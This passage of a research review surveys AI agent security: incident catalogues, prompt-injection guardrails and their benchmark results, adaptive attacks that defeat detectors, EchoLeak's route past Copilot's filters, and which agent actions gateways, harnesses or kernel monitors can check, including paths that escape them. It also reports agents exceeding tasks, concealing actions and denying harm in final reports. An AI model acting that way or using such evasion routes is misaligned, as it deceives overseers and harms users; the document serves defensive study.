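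To test these explanations, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions. Nearly every version had a control designed to remove only the hazard that the original report blamed. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. In one rebuilt incident, the agent has to reorganise documents that a Mac has moved to iCloud and replaced with empty placeholders. The agent copies the placeholders, deletes the originals and loses the files. Codex and Claude Code, running unattended with approval prompts off, each made this mistake in all three runs, but they caused no harm in nine other rebuilt incidents.

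The Agent Incident Registry separates real from possible harm more explicitly. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026, and marked harm as realised only if somebody suffered it.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
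| Disclosure of a weakness to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up more than half of the registry but account for only 5 of its 184 cases of realised harm. A prolific research team can therefore change the registry's overall makeup without any customer being affected. For example, a single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main group, which covers cases where a generative AI system took the action itself, and none of those 75 involved realised harm.

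Attacks account for a larger share of the harm in this registry than in ROGUE-AI. In its main group, Kumar and colleagues count 81 records of realised harm, of which 44 were attacks in the wild, 34 were failures without an attacker, and 3 came from disclosures or demonstrations. Failures without an attacker make up 42% of these records, compared with 86% of the cases of harm in ROGUE-AI. The difference probably comes from what each team counted. The registry's attacks include malicious packages and conventional software flaws, while ROGUE-AI keeps 10 attack campaigns from threat reports separate from its 72 cases of harm in the wild. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Their second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so it is unknown how closely two independent reviewers would agree.

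Other collections select for a particular kind of failure. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a chart by the AI evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted to conceal something. These cases show that such behaviour happens, but not what share of all failures it makes up.

### OWASP's round-up and the Meta data exposure

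OWASP (2026) also publishes a round-up of incidents, and the edition for January to early April 2026 mixes very different events. In the first of its eight cases, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help break into Mexican government systems and steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. They did not target any agent that the government ran, so a product that secures an organisation's own agents would have had nothing to inspect.

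Researchers disclosed two more of the cases, a weakness in Google's Vertex AI and another, called GrafanaGhost, in the AI features of the monitoring software Grafana. In another case, an OpenClaw assistant deleted a user's emails with no attacker involved. Criminals also exploited a conventional flaw in Flowise, a platform for building agents, and used an accidental leak of Claude Code's source code as bait for malware. A breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, began with malicious versions of a software tool. OWASP concludes that prompt injection has become a practical way to leak company data, but the only prompt injection among the eight cases is GrafanaGhost, a research disclosure. OWASP's round-up for the second quarter also combines incidents with technical disclosures, so these reports are useful for finding cases but not for counting attacks on agents.

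The remaining case happened at Meta in March 2026. An employee posted a technical question on a company discussion board and applied the fix an AI agent suggested. The change gave Meta's engineers access to a large amount of sensitive user and company data for two hours. According to OWASP, which summarises a report in The Guardian, the exposure triggered a major internal security alert, and Meta denied that anyone had mishandled user data.

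It is hard to see which agent-security product would have prevented this. A gateway in front of the agent would have processed an ordinary forum post, and an identity product would have found an employee using their own permissions. OWASP recommends requiring approval for any change that affects who can see data. That is a control on Meta's data systems, and it would work just as well if the bad advice came from a colleague. ROGUE-AI's rules would probably exclude the case because a person took the harmful step, but Kumar and colleagues include 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, 31 of which involved realised harm.

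Keeping a person between the agent and the system does not guarantee safety. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public repositories and identified 12 ways that interaction between people and agents fails. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent took the lead. When agents had more autonomy, the failures included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent.

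### Does the market defend against the wrong thing?

About half of the vendors in Prompt Security's directory sell runtime protection or guardrails, yet prompt injection accounts for only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI. This is some evidence that companies are buying the wrong defences. As Wang and colleagues point out in the ROGUE-AI paper, a detector of injected instructions can't catch an agent that deletes the wrong database, because there is no injected instruction to find. But the low count doesn't show that injection hardly matters. Few cases may have been recorded because defences work, few attackers have tried it, or victims haven't noticed.

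Defences inside the models, at least, have clearly improved. In tests of rebuilt versions of 12 published injection exploits, five current models caused harm in 2 of 180 runs, even though the injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 runs with logs. When the researchers re-ran eight of these exploits on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, five worked. The runs with current models used no separate security product, so the improvement is the model developers' work, but the attacks were fixed and already public. Attackers who adapt do much better, as with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant.

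Attackers can also work through a malicious tool or package that the user has installed. In rebuilt incidents of this kind, the five models caused harm in 49 to 73% of runs. Incident catalogues can't show what commercial products have stopped, because an attack that a filter blocks usually leaves no incident to report. Kumar and colleagues also note that people seldom publicise controls that work.

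A shortage of attackers is also a plausible reason why so few attacks have been documented. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the extensive academic literature on attacking AI systems with the small number of documented attacks in real use. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which criminals preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software. This explains well why attacks that need expert tuning against a particular model are rare. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because hiding a sentence in an invoice takes almost no effort. If criminals simply haven't started using these attacks yet, incident counts from 2026 are a poor guide to what a company will need in 2027.

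Some attacks have probably gone unnoticed, because injection tends to cause harm that is hard to notice. Stolen data, unlike a deleted database, is still there afterwards, and 44 of the 76 injections that researchers demonstrated disclosed data. The agent may also fail to report the harm. In ROGUE-AI's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied it in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Pustozerova and colleagues add that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short to recognise a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

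The real cases also involve few agents like the one in accounts payable. ROGUE-AI lists 17 incidents with enterprise agents, and untrusted instructions, its label for prompt injection, caused 15 of them. Only two injections of any kind caused harm in the wild, so at most four of the 72 harmful cases can involve an enterprise agent (those two, plus the two enterprise incidents with other causes). Coding agents are much more common in the catalogue, with 67 of its 199 incidents. A company whose agent reads email from strangers would be unwise to drop its injection defences on this evidence.

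Buying nothing else would be equally unwise. Preventing wrong targets and unchecked authority requires narrower credentials, checks on actions and human approval, which are closer to what identity products and gateways offer. With checks at the tool layer, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 runs. When the researchers reworked an action to get around the check, harm occurred in 98 of 352 runs. Asking a simulated user to confirm each action prevented all harm, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence.

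These results are a best case, because each defence was designed for a failure that had already happened. Wang and colleagues took each one from the incident's own report or from the vendor's fix. A company setting up a gateway has to write its rules before it knows how the agent will fail.

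## How well do prompt firewalls and guardrails protect an agent?

Guardrails catch many crude attacks on agents, and the better ones rarely interrupt legitimate work. But attackers who can study a guardrail and keep trying usually get past it. Some popular guardrails also block so many harmless tool results that the agent can hardly finish a task.

A guardrail can read text at several points in an agent's loop: the user's request, content the agent retrieves, the results of tool calls, the tool calls the model proposes, and the final output. For an agent that handles accounts payable, these might be, in order, an employee's instruction, a supplier's email, a record from the order database, a payment request, and the final report.

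### How guardrails decide what to block

Most guardrails use one or more of these designs.

| Design | Where it usually reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | User input, retrieved content, tool results | The meaning of the text |
| Trained classifier | User input, retrieved content, tool results | The user's request, and any record that could confirm a claim |
| Second model as judge | Tool results or proposed tool calls, along with the user's request | Company records outside the conversation |
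| Data-leak filter | Proposed tool calls, final output | The reason for sending the data |

Pattern rules search for wording from known attacks. They run quickly and take little compute, but rewording an attack can defeat them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the rules in prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler indirect injections. For example, an invoice announcing that a supplier has changed banks may not contain any wording the rules look for.

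A trained classifier is a small model that learns from examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each passage and blocks those that score above a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector work this way. Most classifiers receive only the passage, so they can't check whether an instruction in it fits what the user wanted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's pairs of emails showed that they also can't check whether a department head really approved a refund.

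A judge is a second language model instructed to decide whether a tool result or a proposed action fits the user's request. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail system, combines a judge with a jailbreak detector and a scanner for insecure code, according to *guardscope* (2026). Judges have more context than classifiers, but they are slower and more expensive. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails, including the commercial product Lakera Guard, on isolated texts rather than agent tasks. Closed frontier models acting as judges cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised detectors for detecting jailbreaks. Two specialised detectors did best at detecting prompt injection.

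A judge is also a language model, so injected text can mislead it too. Claude Code's judge, called auto mode, allows or blocks the agent's tool calls. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the judge never receives the results of those calls, so malicious text in a file or web page can't influence it. But a judge like this could not compare a payment with the invoice it is meant to pay.

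Data-leak filters look for sensitive content, such as card numbers or passwords, in whatever is about to leave the system, so they don't have to recognise the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output filter in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the researchers had planted the secrets, and a known password is much easier to recognise than a paraphrased confidential plan. Such a filter also wouldn't prevent the invoice fraud, which sends money to the wrong account without leaking any data.

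### How guardrails perform on agent tasks

Many tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tools. It has 97 tasks and 629 security cases. Each case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, and plants the attacker's instructions in data that a tool returns. The benchmark measures whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

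In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) used AgentDojo to test 15 detectors and two judges. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for every task without any attacks, so every alarm was false. At its default threshold, version 2 of Protect AI's detector flagged 30% of the tool results, enough to block 69% of the tasks. PIGuard, another open detector, gave its maximum risk score to a message confirming a password change.

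Liu then added attacks from AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. For these tests, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked (default threshold) | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
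|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | not tested | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would buy PIGuard, which misses 98% of the AgentDojo attacks at this threshold. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool results that contained planted instructions. That detector did best on both agent benchmarks, although its training data did not include their attacks. Liu therefore mainly recommends testing a detector on the agent's own tool results. The study did not include closed commercial services, so a buyer can't assume that they do better or worse.

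Harmless content in the AgentDojo benchmark rarely contains instructions, so a detector can score well by treating every instruction as an attack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before checkout. With no attack and no defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. It completed none with Protect AI's detector and 10% with PIGuard. Three members of the team also created PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

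Prompt Guard 2 reduced the share of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 38% to 27%, but the agent completed only 21% of its tasks under attack, compared with 56% without the detector. When Prompt Guard 2 detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. For example, it would discard a supplier's real invoice along with the injected text. It did little harm to the agent's work when there was no attack.

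*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks, using real commands in isolated containers. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and 56 attacks hidden in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. Across 19 models without defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The team then tested defences on a subset where agents were most vulnerable, with 58.2% of attacks succeeding before defences were added. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which screen chats for unsafe content, each reduced this only to about 44%. Adding explicit warnings about injection to the agent's prompt reduced it to 14.3%, although some models then completed fewer tasks.

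Llama Guard also did poorly in *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which tested malicious tool descriptions. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attacks' success only slightly, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more attacks succeeded with the guardrail than without it. The descriptions presented the harmful step as necessary for the tool to work, so the guardrail detected nothing that looked like an attack.

Judges generally do better on fixed attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) tested detection on 1,272 synthetic injections aimed at agents. At a strict threshold, five classifiers caught none, while GPT-4.1-mini as a judge caught 75%. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, a two-pass judge cut unsafe actions from 82.5% of attacked runs to 10%. *ActGuard* (2026), which checks each proposed action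 before it runs, let 0.42% of AgentDojo's attacks succeed, and the agent still completed about 60% of its tasks under attack.

These results don't hold for every model that checks tool calls. According to *ToolSafe* (2026), most such models recognise a harmful call when the user's request is malicious, but do much worse when injected text prompts the call. An injection earlier in the conversation also makes many of them flag harmless calls.

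### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is one of the few widely used guardrails with published error rates on agent tasks. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would check tool calls by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It mainly guards against accidents. Anthropic's examples from its own log include an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another that tried to run a migration on a production database.

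The judge works in two stages, and gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of them. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. The second reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

People reviewing the same actions may do much worse than auto mode. Hyrax reports a later test in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (14%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed steady.

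A harder test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave a very different result. The researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked about 20% of the permitted ones. Accounts payable work may resemble this test more than Anthropic's. In Zhao and Lin's payment case, for example, the permitted approval differed from the forbidden one only in when a notice took effect.

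### Small error rates over many checks

A guardrail may check an agent dozens of times in one task. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, false alarms would interrupt about 39% of clean tasks that involve 50 checks (1 − 0.99^50).

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If a guardrail misses 5% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one through.

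Real errors are not fully independent, but calculating false alarms as if they were can give a result close to the measured rate. In Liu's test, the first version of Protect AI's detector flagged 3.5% of harmless AgentDojo results and blocked 12.4% of tasks. Tasks averaged about 3.5 results each, so independence would predict 12%. By the same calculation, auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 18% of tasks with 50 tool calls. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one company's team found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions, though some denials were presumably correct and session lengths varied.

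Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how often repeated attacks succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some targets probably resisted almost every version of the attack while others failed after a few attempts. These figures are for the model, not a separate guardrail, but the same pattern could arise with a detector that reliably recognises some kinds of attack and misses others.

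A guardrail that only slightly lowers an attack's chance of success gives little protection if the attacker can retry. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model with and without a guardrail in its prompt. The guardrail reduced the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 50% to 46% per attempt. Over ten attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

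### Attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks that researchers wrote before they chose the defence. The most important evidence on attacks tailored to a defence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, measured how the defended system responded, and used the result to write a better one. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

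The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Four of the 12 were filters:

- The Protect AI detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's commercial product Model Armor each failed against more than 90% of attacks.
- PIGuard did somewhat better, but 71% of attacks succeeded.

Using several detectors together didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine company notices, and a detector strict enough to block them would also have blocked much more harmless text. Defences that added reminders to the agent's prompt did no better. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, so INFUSE's 14.3% for a similar defence is weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

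This was deliberately a very hard test. The automated attacker had plenty of computing power and received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal who emails an invoice to a company doesn't normally learn its score. But human participants, who had only limited information and feedback, together succeeded in every scenario the team tested. An attacker may also be able to buy the same product and practise on it.

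Later work has mostly supported these findings. When Munirathinam adapted attacks to one of prompt-shield's newer detectors, the number it caught fell from 19 of 20 to none. *AutoPI* (2026) turns fixed benchmarks into adaptive ones and searches for different kinds of attack, because a defence that learns to stop many versions of one kind may still miss another kind.

Defences that restrict what the agent can do, whatever text it reads, have had more encouraging results. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one adapted attack, on a small model, so stronger attackers might do better.

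### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that injected text could also get past a filter in a major commercial product. Copilot retrieves a user's emails and documents to answer questions, and the attacker's email could be among them. Researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

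Microsoft had a classifier for this type of attack, but the email got past it by looking like normal business correspondence, as BeyondMachines explains. Other controls meant to keep the data inside also failed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack avoided a filter that removed links, then sent the data out through an automatically loaded image and a Microsoft service that the security rules trusted.

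Willison (2025) identifies a more general cause. Copilot combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. If any of the three had been missing, the leak would have failed even though the classifier missed the email. The accounts-payable agent has all three and can also send money.

### Guardrails as one layer of defence

Defenders of guardrails reply that nobody should rely on one alone. *Gandalf the Red*, a paper from the guardrail company Lakera, recommends limiting what a system can do, using several layers of defence and updating them as attacks change. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

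There is good evidence that layered defences make attacks harder. Hashmi and colleagues analysed a public Microsoft challenge in which people submitted about 460,000 attacks on an email assistant. The defences detected about half. Another 47% got past them, but the assistant did not make the tool call that the attacker wanted. The assistant's own resistance therefore stopped almost as many attacks as the detectors did. Only 0.72% of submissions achieved everything the attacker intended, but that is still more than 3,300 attacks, and a single success can be enough to obtain a fraudulent payment.

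Extra layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Munirathinam adapted 20 attacks to evade a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. That detector caught none of them, but the full set of prompt-shield detectors caught all 20. However, the attacks were designed to evade only that one detector. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors by adapting their attacks to the whole system. Two classifiers with similar training data are likely to miss many of the same emails, so buying both may add more false alarms than protection.

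Guardrails are also a reasonable defense against accidents, but how well they work depends on their design. A data-leak filter can stop an agent from pasting a password into an email, whether or not anyone has attacked the agent. A judge can stop some actions that go beyond the user's request, as auto mode does. A detector of injected instructions would not stop payment of the 300 disputed invoices, and a judge might not either, unless its input showed that they were disputed.

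For the accounts-payable agent, this evidence supports screening suppliers' emails with a detector that raises few false alarms on the company's own mail, but not treating a passed screening as sufficient reason to change a supplier's bank details.

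## Which of an agent's actions can a runtime product check?

A runtime product can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. For example, if an agent runs a script on its own computer, the script can send files out without going through a gateway in front of the agent's tools. Products that sit deeper in the system catch more of these actions but get less information about what each one is for.

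An instruction to an agent is not a check, because it can't block an action the agent attempts. Many teams write their limits into a rules file that a coding agent reads when it starts. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared such a file with a gate, a simple filter with no model in it, placed between the agents and a mock service. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross it five times, twice with the rules file in place, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. With no gate and a neutral file, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The study can't show whether the rules file discourages attempts, because one agent made all five gated attempts and, due to an error in the run script, Dhuri never tested the file against this service without the gate.

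### Where a check can sit

Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays an invoice by calling a payment tool on an MCP server, which it reaches over the web through a gateway. It also runs a script that turns a scanned invoice into text. Without anyone at the company knowing, the script also reads the supplier list and uploads it to an outside address.

The gateway receives the payment request as a structured message with the tool's name, the supplier, the account number and the amount. A rule could reject any payment that is over the limit or whose account number differs from the supplier's record. The gateway receives no information about the script. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for products that check agents' actions, lists direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands as the main gaps in what a gateway covers.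 A gateway also lacks the employee's original request unless the company passes it along. But it is easy to install, because only the address of the tool server changes. If it breaks down, tool calls also fail instead of going through unchecked.

The harness applies its own permission checks earlier, before each tool call, and can run the call, refuse it or prompt the user for approval. It has access to the conversation and the tool's name and arguments. It therefore receives the payment request and the command that starts the script, but not what the script does next.

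Some calls also pass through this position with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The harness always allows reading and searching files, allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the judge, and sends shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools to the judge. Users loosen the checks further. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Many of the rules cover any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything, but auto mode ignores rules that broad.

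A policy engine can also run inside the agent's process, where it applies written rules to tool calls. The AARM specification rates this position best for context, because the engine can have access to the original request, the full conversation and the agent's memory. The engine could compare the payment with what the employee asked for. But it checks only the code that developers have connected to it, and a bug or malicious code in the same process can call a tool without going through the engine.

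A sandbox restricts which files a program can open and which addresses it can contact. The same limits apply to any program it starts. A sandbox that covered the script could block the upload even if no one recognised it as theft.

The last position is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, security products can use a feature called eBPF to attach small programs at points called hooks, where they can record or block these requests. A kernel sensor could record that the script opened the supplier list and then connected to an unfamiliar address. For the payment, it would record an encrypted connection to the payment server, which would look the same whichever account the money went to.

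Customers can use these positions only on systems they control. Agents such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot run on their vendors' computers. According to the AARM specification, the vendor would have to make such an agent pause before each tool call and wait for a decision from the customer's policy service.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

*guardscope*, a November 2026 study by Toyoda and two colleagues, gives the most systematic account of these positions. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect and compares them across eight designs: no control, three kinds of gateway, harness permissions, harness permissions with a gateway, an in-process policy engine, and a kernel control.

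The table shows the predicted results for the designs with a control. "Depends" means the result varies with how a company sets up the system. The full gateway also handles calls to tool servers on the agent's own computer, and works alongside a network block on direct connections. The fourth column covers three designs with the same results: harness permissions, harness permissions with a gateway, and the in-process engine.

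| How the action takes effect | Basic gateway | Full gateway | Harness or in-process | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool changes only the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| The harness's own code opens a file or connection | No | No | No | Yes |
| The harness starts a program or script | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code connects directly to the network | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Code goes through a helper service on the same computer | No | No | No | Yes |
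| Tool call over HTTP, the web's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call to a local server through a pipe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One tool calls another tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| The agent hands work to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| The harness gives a job to a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
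| A program keeps running after its tool call ends | No | No | No | Yes |
| The harness acts on model output without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| The harness makes another kind of request to a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

The basic gateway reliably checks one path, the full gateway three, and harness permissions five. The remaining gateway design adds only the network block to the basic gateway, so it still checks one path. Putting a gateway in front of a harness that already checks its tool calls means the same calls are checked twice, and it covers no new paths. The kernel position covers 13 paths in principle.

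Five paths escape every design below the kernel, and combining those designs doesn't help:

- file and network operations by the harness's own code
- connections through a local helper service
- scheduled jobs
- programs that outlive their tool call
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

In accounts payable, for example, the invoice script could leave a program running that uploads the supplier list at midnight, long after the harness checked the command that started the script.

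The first of these five is debatable. The study's examples are Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files, but according to Anthropic's documentation, these tools follow the harness's permission rules. The harness can therefore refuse the tool call, even though it doesn't observe the file operation that follows. For a harness like Claude Code, it would be fair to count this as a sixth checked path.

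The number of paths also doesn't measure risk, because agents differ in which paths they use. If an agent can only call tools over HTTP, even the basic gateway receives everything it does. A coding agent with a command line may use most of the 15 paths in an afternoon. The paths are most useful as a list of things to ask about a particular agent.

Existing controls are concentrated in designs with narrow coverage. The researchers sorted deployed systems into the eight designs, relying mostly on source code and documentation. Gateways formed the largest group, and only one system, ActPlane, enforced policy from the kernel.

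### What the measured runs found

To test the predictions, the researchers replayed the same 15 actions through every design, with no language model involved. Seven actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or connected directly to the network. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's own log. They needed the comparison because a control can't log an action that never reaches it.

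The basic gateway made decisions only about HTTP tool calls. Adding the network block stopped two direct connections. With harness permissions and the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. A company reading only the logs from that setup would see all the tool calls but none of the other eight actions.

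ActPlane, the kernel control, did no better in the number of actions it checked. It checked seven, allowing six and killing one program as the program started. It missed eight, all seven tool calls and one network message, because it had no hooks that covered them. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the team mentions trying. A kernel product can therefore check far fewer paths than the 13 its position allows.

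Harness permissions checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, although nobody ran that combination. The researchers recommend pairing harness checks with kernel monitoring.

These runs tested only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, calls to local tool servers through a pipe, operations by the harness's own code, and direct network connections. The rest of the table, including every "depends", is based on analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that an action reached a control that could have allowed or blocked it. A gateway with a rule that allows every payment would score the same as one that compares account numbers.

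### Seeing more and understanding less

The AARM specification gives an example of permitted steps that add up to a leak. An agent is asked to summarise quarterly sales for a company's leadership. It queries the customer database, then emails customer data to an outside partner. A gateway that keeps a history of the session can apply a rule that forbids outside email once the agent has read personal data. A kernel sensor would record two network connections, probably encrypted, among the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine. The specification therefore bars vendors from claiming to meet it with kernel monitoring alone.

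*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this problem by having an agent write the kernel rules. The paper's study of instruction files from 64 popular software projects found that 83% of the policies concerned something a computer system could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But nearly three quarters of those policies left out details that a rule needs. "Run the tests before committing", for instance, omits the command that runs the tests. The agent reads the project, fills in the command and writes a rule, which the kernel enforces.

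The ActPlane evaluation used 38 such rules and 114 violations. Some violations were direct tool calls, some happened inside a script the agent had written earlier, and others were hidden in a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of them, compared with 34 to 40% for three systems that check tool calls. Those systems caught almost none of the hidden violations. ActPlane slowed the computer by 1.9 to 8.4%.

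This is good evidence that checks on tool calls miss what scripts do, but it is an easier test for ActPlane than the one in *guardscope*, because Zheng and colleagues used only rules that the operating system can enforce. ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, and a rule that names the program Git won't match a different program that does the same job. ActPlane also couldn't enforce a limit on the amount of a payment, because the amount is inside an encrypted message.

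An explanation also makes the agent more likely to change course. When ActPlane showed the agent which rule it had broken and what to do instead, the agent complied after 98% of detected violations. When the kernel only refused the action, the agent complied after 31%.

Even a control in the right place can lack the information to decide. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files the computer can regenerate, but in another, with a different configuration file, it deletes the source code and its history. A judge that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

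Caper first runs an agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It gives a second model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed, and then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Its developers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool hid something destructive, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. With Claude Code's auto mode, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced auto mode, with the same models as agent and judge, 7% did. Caper wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless versions, and auto mode blocked 4%.

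The report of effects mattered more than strictness. In Caper's own harness, the judge blocked 62% of the harmless twins when it had only the conversation, and 1% when it also had the report. Anthropic says it has made a smaller change in the same direction by giving auto mode's judge the state of the repository before a Git command that could discard unsaved work.

Caper covers only shell commands, and a malicious tool could evade it by detecting the test run or waiting until later to do damage. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in these ways. Caper also could not rehearse a payment, because the bank is outside the copy and nothing in the copy can reverse the payment.

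### What sandboxes prevent

Unlike a judge, a sandbox can guarantee that a script won't leak certain data, without assessing the script's intent. If the invoice script can open only the scanned invoice and can't reach the internet, it can't leak the supplier list, whether it is malicious or just badly written. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic making the same point about credentials, which nobody can steal from the sandbox if they never enter it, whatever the cause.

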